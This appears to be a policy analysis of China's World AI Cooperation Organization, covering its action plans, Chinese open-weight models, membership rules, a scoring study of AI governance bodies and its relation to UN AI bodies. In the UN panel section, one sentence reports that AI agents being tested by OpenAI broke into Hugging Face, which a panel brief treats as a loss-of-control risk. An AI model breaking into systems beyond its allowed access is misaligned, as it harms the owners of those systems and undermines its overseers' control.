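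In October, at a forum in Xiong'an, a new city near Beijing, China released a progress report on the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All, which it had announced at the UN in 2024. The report covers two years, most of them before WAICO's founding agreement. The plan contained ten actions in five areas, which Global Times lists as infrastructure, industry, training, data and security governance. These areas are close to what China now offers through WAICO. China and the UN Secretariat had already held a workshop in Shanghai for nearly 40 countries earlier in 2024, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

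Veronika Blablová, an expert in the CEIAS collection, concluded in August that WAICO seemed mostly to group together AI activities that China was already carrying out with individual countries. Nothing China has delivered since then contradicts this. It is a fair criticism of the claim that WAICO is new, but it matters less to a government that wants the training and does not mind which Chinese programme provides it.

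### The AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan

On the day of Xi's speech, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, and other departments issued a plan for international cooperation on AI. Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026) lists eight initiatives: data, computing power, open-source ecosystems, applications, training, rules and standards, safety governance, and AI for the common good.

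The departments want countries to build international open-source communities together, according to China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). Lexis China's *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026) mentions platforms for industrial cooperation and the use of AI agents, and lists healthcare, education and agriculture among the fields for new applications. None of the summaries gives a budget, a deadline or a number of countries.

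The consultancy Trivium China, in *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026), called the plan "unmistakably the new body's to-do list", while noting that it does not name WAICO. The overlap is strong, since training, "AI+" projects and open-source work appear both in the plan and among the priorities that officials gave for WAICO. But Chinese ministries wrote the plan for China, and it becomes WAICO's programme only if the Council, which has yet to meet, adopts it. Whether the other members change it would be an early test of how far China runs the organization.

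The NDRC also released ten case studies of Chinese AI cooperation abroad. It was the third such collection in three years, which again suggests that this cooperation began before WAICO.

### Why open-weight models matter to the offer

The most valuable thing China can offer may be the AI model weights that Chinese companies publish, which neither the government nor WAICO produces. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds. Companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI publish many of theirs, so anyone with suitable computers can run the models, train them further on local material and put them into products without asking the developer. American companies mostly keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and charge for access.

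Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on the eve of the 2026 conference. Vaknin writes that K3 comes close to the leading American models on some tasks, and treats it as the technological half of a strategy whose institutional half is WAICO. After the launch, Moonshot was accused of building K3 partly by distillation, or training on the outputs of a stronger model, in this case one of Anthropic's. Moonshot denied this. Skeptics of the accusation noted that the Anthropic model had come out only about two weeks before K3, which left little time to make it a central basis for training.

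Price is a large part of the appeal. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis and the think tank Bruegel, writes in the CEIAS collection that K3 and similar releases approach the best quality "at a fraction of Western list prices". India's World took its estimate of a tenfold saving from industry executives cited in Nikkei Asia. It is a rough figure for commercial users, and a ministry's costs could be quite different. Xinhua gives the example of Airbnb, an American company that uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, called the model very good, fast and cheap.

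Even when a model's weights are free, running it costs money. Kimi K2, a 2025 predecessor of K3, had about a trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary office computer. A health ministry that wanted to run a model of that size would need a server full of expensive chips and staff who could maintain it and test the model for safety. Countries with almost no data centers would have to rent computing power or settle for a much smaller model, so the vagueness of China's promises on computing power matters a great deal.

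### What the usage figures measure

India's World reported that use of Chinese models more than doubled in the last week of June 2026 to 25 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. That was 78% more than the use of American models.

The figures come from OpenRouter, an American marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through a single account. They cover only requests made through that service, though India's World calls them "global usage". They exclude people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly and companies that buy access from a model's developer. In October 2025 Google said it was processing more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, or roughly 300 trillion a week, which is more than seven times the combined Chinese and American figures on OpenRouter eight months later.

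OpenRouter's figures also leave out Chinese models that people download and run privately. Tokens are a poor measure of how many people use a model or how much they spend. One programmer who leaves several AI agents working overnight can use more tokens than a thousand people asking about the weather, and low prices encourage such heavy use.

The figures are good evidence that developers who compare prices and can switch easily often choose Chinese models. They are weak evidence about the whole market and don't show what civil servants in Zambia or Laos use.

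Download counts have similar problems. Chinese open models have passed 10 billion downloads, according to 李. That is more than one for every person alive, so automated systems and repeat downloads must account for most of them. A Kenyan scholar's commentary, which the China Daily website summarized in October, puts the Chinese share of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, at 41%. A share is more informative than a total because automated downloads inflate the count for every country's models, but it still doesn't show how many of the downloaded models people used.

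### The dependence argument

Critics worry that cheap models will leave countries dependent on China. Vaknin makes the case most fully, and it can be set out in four steps:

1. Governments, companies and universities adopt Chinese models because they are good, cheap and open.
2. They build applications on these models and train people to work with them.
3. The more they invest, the more it costs them to change to something else.
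4. The cost of changing gives China lasting influence, even if its models are not the best.

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China similarly sees the popularity of Chinese open models as a rare chance for China to build dependence on its whole range of AI technology. She was writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of expert comments published at Stanford University.

Adoption is the step with the strongest evidence, at least among software developers. Local investment is also likely. The Kenyan commentary recommends it, arguing that engineers in Nairobi, Lagos or Cairo can adapt an open model to local languages and laws without paying Silicon Valley companies.

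It is less clear that switching models would be difficult. The Indian start-ups that switch from American to Chinese models evidently do so without much trouble, and they could presumably switch back. Switching is harder for a hospital that has spent a year testing one model on its own records, and harder still for a government that has bought a Chinese data center to run the model. Even then, much of the investment would remain useful, because engineers can usually use the local data they collected for one model to help adapt another.

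To gain influence over member states, China would need something to withhold, but nobody can withdraw weights that a country has already downloaded. If Moonshot closed, or China fell out with Kenya, a copy of Kimi K3 on a Kenyan server would keep working. Vaknin accepts that open weights can reduce some dependence on the provider.

The reply is convincing for existing models but not future ones. AI improves so quickly that a model that is no longer updated soon falls behind, and China could restrict access to newer ones. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes in DigiChina that media reports suggest some curbs on access to Chinese open models may be coming. It is unclear whether the motive would be safety or fear of losing know-how.

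Influence can also work without threats. Blablová suggests that Chinese norms and standards may spread more through infrastructure and the use of models than through official documents. An official who learned about AI in Shanghai and works with Chinese tools every day may find it natural to adopt Chinese standards. Having downloaded the weights doesn't prevent this kind of influence, though American tools and training can have it too.

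According to Xinhua, the October progress report describes access to technology as the starting point and independent development as the goal. If that is China's goal, it should want trainees to learn to compare models from different countries and replace one with another. The curriculum for the 5,000 training places would show whether it does.

### The American restriction of June 2026

American models also carry a risk of dependence, as the US Commerce Department showed when it briefly restricted foreign use of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to India's World, the department lifted the controls after additional safeguards were introduced. Anthropic does not publish the weights of these models, so foreign users had no copy they could run themselves.

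The episode helped China's case. Blablová argues that confusing and fast-changing American policy could make China look like the steadier partner. That impression may not last, because China has also used export controls, including on rare earths in 2025, and could change its current policy of allowing access to its open models.

What a country risks depends more on how it uses a model than on where the model comes from.

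| How a government uses the model | Who abroad could stop it | What it would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Closed American model, on the developer's servers | The developer or the US government | Its own data and software |
| Open Chinese model, on a Chinese company's servers | The company or the Chinese government | The option of running the same model elsewhere |
| Open Chinese model, on another foreign company's servers | That company or its government | The option of moving to another host |
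| Open model from any country, on its own machines | Nobody, for the version it has | That version, without guaranteed updates |

Some American companies release open weights too. OpenAI did so in 2025, and Google has the Gemma family of open models. A cautious government with the necessary hardware could run both a Chinese and an American model on its own machines.

### Can open weights pay for themselves?

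García Herrero's main doubt about the Chinese offer is commercial. She argues in the CEIAS collection that a company that publishes its model's weights cannot charge much for them, because others can run the same model and charge less. Fierce competition among Chinese companies pushes prices down further. As a result, she thinks, these companies produce excellent technology but earn almost no visible profit from it, and may lack the money to keep competing. She points to falling technology shares as a sign that investors agree.

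Schaefer reported similar speculation that Chinese companies would not be able to keep releasing their models openly. Each generation costs more to train, which makes closed models more tempting, and more powerful models are riskier to release openly. But she read Xi's praise of open source as a sign that China was not ready to give it up.

Alibaba sells cloud computing, so a free model can bring it paying customers. The Chinese government could also subsidize open models if it decided that their diplomatic value was worth the cost. Smaller companies with no other business have fewer ways to fund free models. One of them is Moonshot, which made the model that attracted so much attention in July.

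WAICO's members risk relying on companies that have promised them nothing, because the most useful part of China's offer is the model weights those companies publish. Xi's training pledge runs until 2031, but no Chinese developer is known to have committed to publishing weights for that long.

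## Membership without a values test

WAICO says that any sovereign state may join, whatever its political system, according to SESEC. When China proposed the organization in 2025, Ma Zhaoxu of its foreign ministry said that membership would be open to any willing government, Outlook Business reports. In November 2026, the ministry again invited more countries to join and mentioned no political condition, according to 曹 and 孙.

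Several other bodies that work on AI apply a values test, which requires states to share stated political values, such as democracy or human rights, before joining.

### What the open rule does and does not mean

WAICO's agreement refers to the purposes of the UN Charter, which include encouraging respect for human rights. But no summary of the agreement reports a values test, in which someone would judge a government's politics before letting it in. Laos, a one-party state, and Brazil, a multiparty democracy, signed on the same terms.

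The rule does not guarantee admission either. If the Council votes on later applicants, it could reject one for reasons unrelated to democracy.

The phrase "any state" also leaves open what counts as a state. China regards Taiwan as part of its own territory, so Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips, has no realistic way to join. Kosovo would face a similar problem, because China, Russia and Serbia do not recognize it. The dozen or so countries that recognize Taiwan, such as Paraguay, would also find it hard to join, so a state's foreign policy may keep it out of WAICO even though its form of government seems not to.

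### How other bodies admit members

SESEC compares WAICO most directly with the **Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence**. The partnership began in 2020 with fifteen members, including India, Mexico and the European Union, and had 29 by the end of 2022. Its founders committed to AI that respects human rights and their shared democratic values, and existing members decide on applicants. In 2024 it merged with the AI work of the OECD, which brought its membership to 44 countries. India, Brazil and Senegal all belong, so the values test does not keep out every developing country.

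The OECD's AI principles, a non-binding recommendation from 2019 that was updated in 2024, have a looser entry rule. OECD members adopted them, and other countries can adhere to them. The principles call for respect for human rights and democratic values, but the adherents include Egypt and Saudi Arabia, which are not generally considered democracies.

In June 2019 the G20, which includes China and Russia, adopted AI principles based on the OECD's, with much the same language about democratic values. China has therefore accepted such wording in a non-binding text. Its objection to values-based bodies may have more to do with who judges its conduct.

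**The Council of Europe's AI convention** has the most elaborate rule. According to the text in the Council of the European Union's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024), three groups may sign: the Council of Europe's members, the European Union, and outside states that helped draft the convention. Eleven outside states helped, including the United States, Japan, Mexico and Argentina. Any other country, such as Brazil or India, can join only by invitation, once the convention is in force and with the unanimous consent of the existing parties.

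The parties state in the convention's preamble that they hope to work with states "that share the same values". After a state joins, they may also restrict its part in the convention's work if the Council of Europe expels it for serious violations of human rights or the rule of law. The Council expelled Russia in 2022, before the convention existed.

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. In June 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 20 signatories, and only the European Union had ratified. Georgia is the only one of the 20 also known to have signed the WAICO agreement.

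The G7 has no application procedure. Its members are Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. In 2023 they agreed through the Hiroshima Process on a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Around fifty countries have since supported the process through a "Friends Group", but they have no vote in the G7. The OECD now collects reports from companies on how they follow the code.

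**The network of AI safety institutes** links government bodies that test advanced models. It started in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. New members need an invitation. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Kenya is the only member that has signed the WAICO agreement.

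### The summits and the Manchester Compact

The AI summits show that a Western government can run an AI forum without a values test. Each host decides whom to invite, and Britain invited China to the first summit although some British politicians objected.

| Summit | Who endorsed the main statement | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
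| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 and the EU (ministers) | No, though it attended the ministers' session | Yes |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries | Yes | No |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries | Yes | Yes |

The summits have become broader, and their focus has moved from the dangers of the most advanced models towards economic benefits and access. India's 2026 summit had an agenda fairly close to WAICO's, and far more countries backed its declaration than backed WAICO. But a summit cannot run a training programme between meetings, and attending one summit gives a country no right to a seat at the next.

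Britain has since proposed another kind of agreement, a "Manchester Compact", which it plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*). The compact would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

These would be conditions on how countries handle AI, and a government could meet all of them without being a democracy. The G20 includes five WAICO signatories (Brazil, China, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa) and normally works by consensus, so it would be unlikely to adopt a values test. It is unclear whether countries outside the G20 could sign. The Compact is only a proposal, and in early December it had no agreed text.

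### The study that mapped WAICO's position

Guey and colleagues made the most systematic case that WAICO's combination of features is new. In June 2026, before the agreement existed, they compared China's proposal with fourteen other arrangements. They picked prominent examples from four blocs: eight Western or like-minded, two from the UN system, two led by China, and three from BRICS, the African Union and ASEAN.

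They coded each arrangement from a public document. They recorded its entry rule and scored it for breadth, from 0 (a closed club) to 1 (universal membership). They also scored its emphasis on development from 0 to 2 and its formalization (how much of an institution's machinery it had) from 0 to 5.

The main measure is "orientation". The researchers looked for seven families of principles in each document and gave each family 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how strongly the document emphasized it. Five of the seven go into the formula:

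orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A negative score means that a document leans towards rights and safety, and a positive one that it leans towards sovereignty and development.

| Arrangement | Entry rule as coded | Orientation | Breadth | Development | Formalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO (as proposed) | Universal | +2.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI | Club | +2.0 | 0.40 | 2 | 1 |
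| China's Global AI Governance Initiative | Universal | +1.5 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
| African Union AI strategy | Regional | +1.5 | 0.33 | 2 | 2 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | Universal | +1.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 3 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | Universal | 0.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 3 |
| ASEAN guide | Regional | 0.0 | 0.33 | 1 | 2 |
| Seoul summit | Club | −0.5 | 0.55 | 1 | 2 |
| Bletchley summit | Club | −1.0 | 0.60 | 0 | 2 |
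| Global Partnership on AI | Values | −1.0 | 0.50 | 1 | 4 |
| OECD principles | Capability | −1.0 | 0.50 | 0 | 4 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Values | −1.0 | 0.25 | 0 | 3 |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | Values | −1.5 | 0.30 | 0 | 3 |
| Council of Europe convention | Values | −1.5 | 0.40 | 0 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | Regional | −2.0 | 0.33 | 0 | 5 |

The EU AI Act's score is the easiest to work through. The most the formula can subtract is 2, so a total of −2.0 requires full marks for rights and safety and nothing for the other three families:

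(0 + 0 + 0) − (1 + 1) = −2.0

WAICO's +2.0 could come from fifteen different combinations of the five scores. China's 2025 action plan lists safety among its principles, so WAICO probably received something for it. If it got 0.5 for safety and nothing for rights, the other three scores must add up to 2.5, for example:

(1 + 1 + 0.5) − (0 + 0.5) = +2.0

Guey and colleagues then plotted orientation against breadth. They judge that only WAICO and the 2023 Initiative have universal membership and clearly lean towards sovereignty and development. Since the Initiative is a declaration, they conclude that no organization held that position before WAICO. They also found that none of the eight Western arrangements made development central, and six scored zero for it.

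They think WAICO is best suited to be a place where developing countries could agree on a common position to take to larger forums. They also find it plausible as a competitor to the Western clubs or a complement to the UN.

### How well the study holds up

Whether the position is empty depends partly on where one draws its boundary. UNESCO's recommendation also scores 1.00 for breadth and 2 for development, and its orientation of +1.0 is half a point below that of China's Initiative. Guey and colleagues place UNESCO "near the center" and the Initiative in the sovereignty-and-development corner, but a half-point change in one judgment could have given the two the same orientation.

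The formula is also lopsided, because it adds three families and subtracts two. A document that gave full weight to all five would score +1, even though it favored neither side. Averaging each side before subtracting can correct this. WAICO then scores between +0.50 and +0.67, depending on its component scores, and UNESCO between 0 and +0.33. WAICO stays on the sovereignty-and-development side of UNESCO in every case, so this part of the finding does not depend on the weights.

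A more serious problem is that there are too few cases to separate the values test from Western leadership. Guey and colleagues write that the bodies that screen members by shared values are the ones that lean towards rights and safety. But the four Western arrangements with a values test have an average orientation of −1.25, and the four without one average −1.13, almost the same. Western leadership predicts a document's orientation about as well as the values test does.

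The categories are not entirely consistent either. The coding rules list four kinds of entry rule, but the results use a fifth, "club", for BRICS and the first two summits. The paper does not explain what "capability-gated" means for the OECD principles, or why Bletchley scores slightly higher for breadth than Seoul. The two axes may also overlap, because a body that promises open cooperation could gain points for both openness and breadth.

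Guey and colleagues discuss at length the objection that they might have left out the bodies that would fill the gap. They consider the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency that works on the digital divide, the strongest candidate, and also name the G20, the Global Digital Compact and the development banks. They reply that these are not general organizations for governing AI and that their membership rules follow a different logic. They also narrow their claim to say that the novelty lies in a general AI organization combining universal development work, which already existed, with value-neutral membership.

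That reply is reasonable but untested, since they did not score any of the omitted bodies. They also do not discuss the Digital Cooperation Organization, which Saudi Arabia and four other states founded in 2020 and whose members have very different political systems. That organization deals with the whole digital economy, so it does not refute the narrower claim, but it makes WAICO look less unusual.

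Another difficulty is that a proposal can more easily sound open and generous than a negotiated law can. Guey and colleagues acknowledge this problem and try to reduce it by reading each body's statement of purpose. They also say they did not formally test whether different coders would give the same scores.

Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua, a Chinese state university, and the fifth works in Brazil, which has since signed the agreement. They declare no competing interests. Their affiliations are a good reason to check their choices but do not show that any score is wrong. They are also quite critical in places, stressing that WAICO had the least developed machinery of the fifteen cases and that nobody had said who would pay or who would decide.

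### Rescoring WAICO after the signing

The formalization score of 1 out of 5 is out of date. Guey and colleagues designed their dataset so they could add new information about WAICO, but no revised score is publicly known. The scores below are therefore inferred from summaries of the agreement, mainly those by SESEC and China Central Television.

| Feature | In the agreement | In operation, early December 2026 |
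|---|---|---|
| Public charter | Yes | Signed, but probably not in force |
| Secretariat | Yes | No staff announced |
| Budget | No evidence | None announced |
| Voting rules | Yes, though unpublished in the summaries | The Council has yet to meet |
| Defined membership | Yes | Only China and Russia are known to have consented |
| Score | 4 | 0, or 1 if a signed treaty counts as a charter |

The higher score allows a fairer comparison with the rest of the study. Guey and colleagues described every case except WAICO as operating, but the Council of Europe convention had only one of the five ratifications it needed when they gave it 4 points. By the same standard, WAICO also deserves 4, the same score as the convention, the OECD principles and the Global Partnership.

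The large gap between the two columns also shows the limits of the scale. It records only whether a feature exists, so a secretariat of three people gets the same point as one of three thousand.

### Three predictions and the actual signatories

Guey and colleagues made three predictions and said their reading should change if these failed. Readers can now check the predictions against the signatures since July.

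They correctly expected WAICO to attract developing countries that are mostly absent from Western-led bodies. Of the 37 known signatories, 34 are developing economies in the UN's statistics. Only five (Brazil, Georgia, Kenya, Senegal and Serbia) are known to belong to the Global Partnership or the network of safety institutes, or to have signed the Council of Europe convention.

The prediction that the founding arrangements would set no political condition also seems correct, but the evidence is SESEC's summary, not the membership article.

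Finally, they expected little overlap with the Global Partnership. Three countries, Brazil, Senegal and Serbia, belong to the partnership and have signed the WAICO agreement. If the 37 signatories were a random sample of the UN's 193 members, about eight of them would come from the partnership's 44 countries. The overlap is therefore small, as predicted.

The study's three correct predictions are weaker evidence for it than they may seem. China had already announced that WAICO would be open to all and would focus on development, so the first two were fairly safe. The third largely repeats the first, because most of the partnership's members are rich countries. Someone who expected governments to simply follow their existing ties with China and the United States would have made much the same predictions.

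The values test also probably doesn't explain who signed. Guey and colleagues write that it "keeps much of the world outside" bodies like the Global Partnership, but they cite no country that applied and failed. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia had passed the test and signed the WAICO agreement anyway. WAICO's open membership rule probably did matter for Belarus and Cuba, which have no competitive national elections and so would have had little chance of joining the partnership. For most other signatories, free training and good relations with China are simpler explanations.

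No government that China would prefer to keep out is known to have applied to WAICO, so its open membership rule has not yet been tested on a difficult case.

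## Whether WAICO supports the United Nations or competes with it

China presents WAICO as supporting the United Nations. Wang Yi told Guterres in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 that one of China's three main purposes in founding it was to support the UN "in playing its primary role in the field of AI", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Wang Yi Meets with U.N. Secretary-General António Guterres* (2026). A year earlier, Pandaily quoted Chinese officials calling the UN the "main channel" for governing AI and the proposed body a "useful supplement".

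China Economic Review, citing Caixin, described WAICO as part of a push to shape global technology governance "outside the United Nations system". The AI-generated summary on Caixin Global's page only places the organization outside that system, which appears correct as a description of WAICO's legal position.

Both accounts can be true. The OECD is outside the UN and often works with it, while agencies inside the UN sometimes hinder each other's work. Whether WAICO supports or competes with the UN therefore depends only partly on its legal position. It also depends on whether WAICO's work helps the UN's own AI bodies or draws members, money and attention away from them.

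### What a legal link to the UN would be

An organization can have several kinds of formal link to the UN.

| Link | How an organization gets it | What it brings | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized agency | An agreement with the UN's Economic and Social Council, which the General Assembly must approve | A place in the UN system, while keeping its own members, budget and head | WHO, UNESCO |
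| Other relationship agreement | Negotiation with the UN and approval by the General Assembly | Cooperation and reporting on agreed terms | International Atomic Energy Agency |
| Observer status | A General Assembly resolution | The right to attend the Assembly and take part in its work, without a vote | Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank |

WAICO is not known to have any of these links or to have asked for one. Its agreement requires it to follow the purposes of the UN Charter, but this does not create a link, because any organization can write that into its treaty. According to SESEC, WAICO's Council can grant observer status, but that would only give the UN a seat at WAICO's meetings.

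Observer status is the most realistic goal. The General Assembly limits it to states and to intergovernmental organizations whose work covers matters of interest to the Assembly. WAICO should qualify as such an organization once its agreement is in force.

The Assembly's legal committee considers requests each autumn. In early August, its 2026 agenda, in the UN General Assembly's *Sixth Committee (Legal) — 81st session*, listed thirteen requests, including one for the Eurasian Economic Union and one for the secretariat of a convention on wetlands, but none for WAICO. A government could have added one later that month, but seeking a seat for an organization that probably did not yet exist in law would have been odd. If none did, the next opportunity is the autumn of 2027.

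China has obtained observer status for an organization before. It requested this for the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank on 17 August 2018, and the committee agreed without a vote on 1 November, according to the UN General Assembly's *Observer status for the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in the General Assembly*. Britain, France, Germany, Canada and Australia, all members of the bank, were among the sponsors.

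A better comparison may be the Digital Cooperation Organization, which is closer to WAICO in subject and has no large Western members. Saudi Arabia and eight other states requested observer status for it in June 2022. The UN General Assembly's *Observer status for the Digital Cooperation Organization in the General Assembly* records that the committee agreed that November, again without a vote. The sponsors included Oman, Pakistan and Lesotho, which have since signed the WAICO agreement.

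Other requests for observer status have stalled for years. According to the UN General Assembly's *Observer status for the Boao Forum for Asia in the General Assembly*, China and eleven other governments made a request in 2019 for the forum, which holds a yearly conference on the Chinese island of Hainan. That request was still on the agenda in 2026, probably because the forum is not an organization of governments. But a request for a council of Turkic-speaking states was also still pending in 2026, although Kyrgyzstan had argued in a 2015 General Assembly debate that the council fully met the criteria. The committee prefers to act by consensus, so a few determined opponents can hold up an organization that qualifies, and the United States could do this to WAICO.

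### The view that China wants its organizations inside the UN

Sébastien Treyer, head of IDDRI, a French institute for sustainable development, expects bodies like WAICO to move closer to the UN. In *What leadership for global stability?* (Treyer, 2026), he describes them as complementary or parallel to the UN system and writes that they "increasingly aim to integrate fully into it". His two main examples are WAICO and the Global Energy Interconnection Development and Cooperation Organization, a body China created in 2016 that works on linking power grids and on the technical standards for them.

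Treyer points to Guterres's presence at WAICO's launch and to China's plans for AI centers with the African Union, ASEAN and other regional groups. In his view, the UN must itself rebuild cooperation through regional organizations, and China has started earlier. He also suggests that China wanted to outpace the processes begun at the French and Indian AI summits, which would make WAICO more a rival to those summits than to the UN.

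The observer requests for the bank and the Boao Forum support part of this view. They show that China wants the organizations it creates to have a place at the UN, but not that it wants them fully integrated. A specialized agency has to report to the Economic and Social Council and coordinate with dozens of other UN bodies, while an observer gains access and prestige and gives up almost nothing. China would therefore have good reason to prefer observer status for WAICO. Treyer himself finds it very hard to tell what changes China wants in existing multilateral institutions.

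### The Global Digital Compact

The UN adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024 as an annex to a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future. The Compact is not legally binding. It has five objectives: closing digital divides; widening access to the digital economy; keeping the online world open, safe and respectful of human rights; improving data governance; and strengthening international governance of AI.

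WAICO's announced work best fits the first and last of these objectives. Training civil servants in Zambia to use AI would count as carrying out the Compact under almost any interpretation. It is harder to find anything in WAICO's priorities that would advance the objective on an open internet and human rights.

In the CEIAS collection, Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, an organization that defends freedom of expression, argues that China supports the parts of the UN's digital work that governments run (called multilateral) and neglects those in which companies, experts and civil groups also take part (called multistakeholder). His example of the second kind is the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting open to all these groups. If he is right, WAICO could support the UN and still shift the balance within it toward governments, because all of WAICO's members are governments.

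WAICO's signatories do not agree on the Compact either. Just before the Assembly adopted the Pact, Russia proposed an amendment against UN interference in domestic affairs. Congo (Brazzaville), speaking for the African states, moved not to consider it, and the motion passed. Both countries have since signed the WAICO agreement.

### The UN's scientific panel

The Compact called for two new bodies on AI, a scientific panel and a regular meeting of governments. The General Assembly set up both in a resolution on 26 August 2025. A July 2025 draft of the resolution, the UN's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), restricted them to non-military uses of AI.

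The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals and not as delegates of their countries. They review existing research and write a yearly report on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, and can publish shorter briefs between reports. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner.

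Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, explains the design of the UN's AI panel in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The UN's climate panel takes six or seven years to complete a round of reports, partly because governments review the drafts and approve the summaries. The AI panel works much faster and gives governments no such role. Developing countries wanted governments to have some way to guide the panel, but richer countries firmly opposed this. Oweke also doubts that the panel can be fully independent of industry, because four of its members work mainly for large American technology companies.

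The panel has been productive for a body that first met in March 2026. On 1 July it published a preliminary report covering seven areas, from the science of AI to its effects on the economy, security and human rights (Xinhua, 2026, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*). In September it issued its first brief, on the summer's break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*). The brief took about two months, which is faster than the climate panel's procedures would allow.

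### The Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting open to every UN member. The first was in Geneva in July 2026 and the next will be in New York in 2027, and the panel presents its annual report at each, according to a UN spokesman cited in China Daily (2025). Governments, technology companies, academics and civil society attended the Geneva meeting, according to L'Orient Today (2026).

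The Dialogue lets governments compare policies and look for common ground, but it cannot make binding rules. Guterres summed up the first meeting's message as "Technology must serve people", which no government is likely to dispute. Expecting much more from a first meeting would be unfair, but a government that wanted trained staff or computing power would not have obtained either there.

Neither UN body has much money. Under the resolution, the Secretary-General is to support them from existing resources, drawing on a working group of more than 50 UN entities that deal with AI (ITU, *UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI*). Oweke reports that these entities often compete for mandates and shrinking donations. WAICO would therefore add another organization to a field where the UN's own agencies already hinder each other.

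### China's 2024 resolution and the change in American policy

China's claim to support the UN on AI has some basis in its record. On 1 July 2024 the General Assembly unanimously adopted a Chinese-led resolution on AI capacity building. Razdan reported in the South China Morning Post that more than 140 countries, including the United States, co-sponsored it. The resolution called for helping developing countries and for a "free, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory" business environment for AI. It was not binding, like nearly all Assembly resolutions on such subjects.

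China had co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI that March. For a few months, although the two countries were competing at the UN, they mainly supported each other's texts.

American policy changed after President Trump returned to office in 2025. The General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by an overwhelming vote, over strong American objections, according to AP. The United States is also due to leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026. It still takes part in some of the UN's AI work, and it used the Geneva Dialogue to warn against heavy regulation.

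The lack of American support for the UN process makes it easier for China to present itself as the UN's defender. It also weakens the charge that WAICO is the threat to the UN's role in AI. American companies build most of the leading models, so their government's absence is a serious problem for the UN process whether or not WAICO exists.

### Comparing the work

The table compares what the UN does or plans with what officials and the published summaries have attributed to WAICO.

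| Function | At the UN | At WAICO | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | The panel | Nothing reported beyond joint research | WAICO is silent |
| Debate among governments | The Global Dialogue | The Council, for members | Partial duplication |
| Training | A new network of centers, plus several agencies | First priority | Duplication, but demand is large |
| Technical standards | International Telecommunication Union | Among the reported functions | Possible competition |
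| Ethical principles | UNESCO | General aims only | Little overlap |
| Matching users with suppliers | No dedicated AI body | Second priority | WAICO fills a gap |
| Funding | A proposed Global Fund for AI | No known budget | A gap in both |

WAICO could support the UN scientific panel by using its reports. Many WAICO members have few AI researchers and would benefit from reading them. The two would compete only if WAICO set up its own panel that reached different conclusions, and nobody has proposed one.

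As a forum for debate, WAICO's Council is too small to replace the Dialogue, which all 193 UN members can attend. Its members could instead agree on common positions before they go to New York, and critics expect China to benefit from this.

Training is the clearest case of duplication between WAICO and the UN. Guterres has invited countries to nominate centers for a UN-supported network on AI capacity building, and more than 20 have done so, including China. Chinese institutions are already involved in both efforts. On the day Xi announced WAICO, the Fudan University center that ran the April course for developing countries held a forum in Shanghai where members of the UN-supported network reported on their progress (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, 2026, *WAIC Forum Charts a New Course for Global AI Governance*). The duplication does little harm, because far more officials need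 training than these courses can take. It would matter more if China began sending teachers and money to WAICO instead of the network.

A real conflict between WAICO and the UN is most likely over standards. Nearly every state belongs to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, and more than a thousand companies, universities and other organizations also take part. Its standards can spread widely. For example, most online video has at some point used a compression format that ITU developed with two other standards bodies.

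WAICO could harmonize standards by helping its members adopt ITU's and send engineers to ITU meetings, which many poorer countries struggle to afford. It could also write its own standards. A company selling software in Kenya might then have to meet both sets of standards or choose between them. China is already influential at ITU, which a Chinese official, Zhao Houlin, led from 2015 to 2022, so it has less need for a separate venue to write standards. It is unclear from the published summaries which approach WAICO will take.

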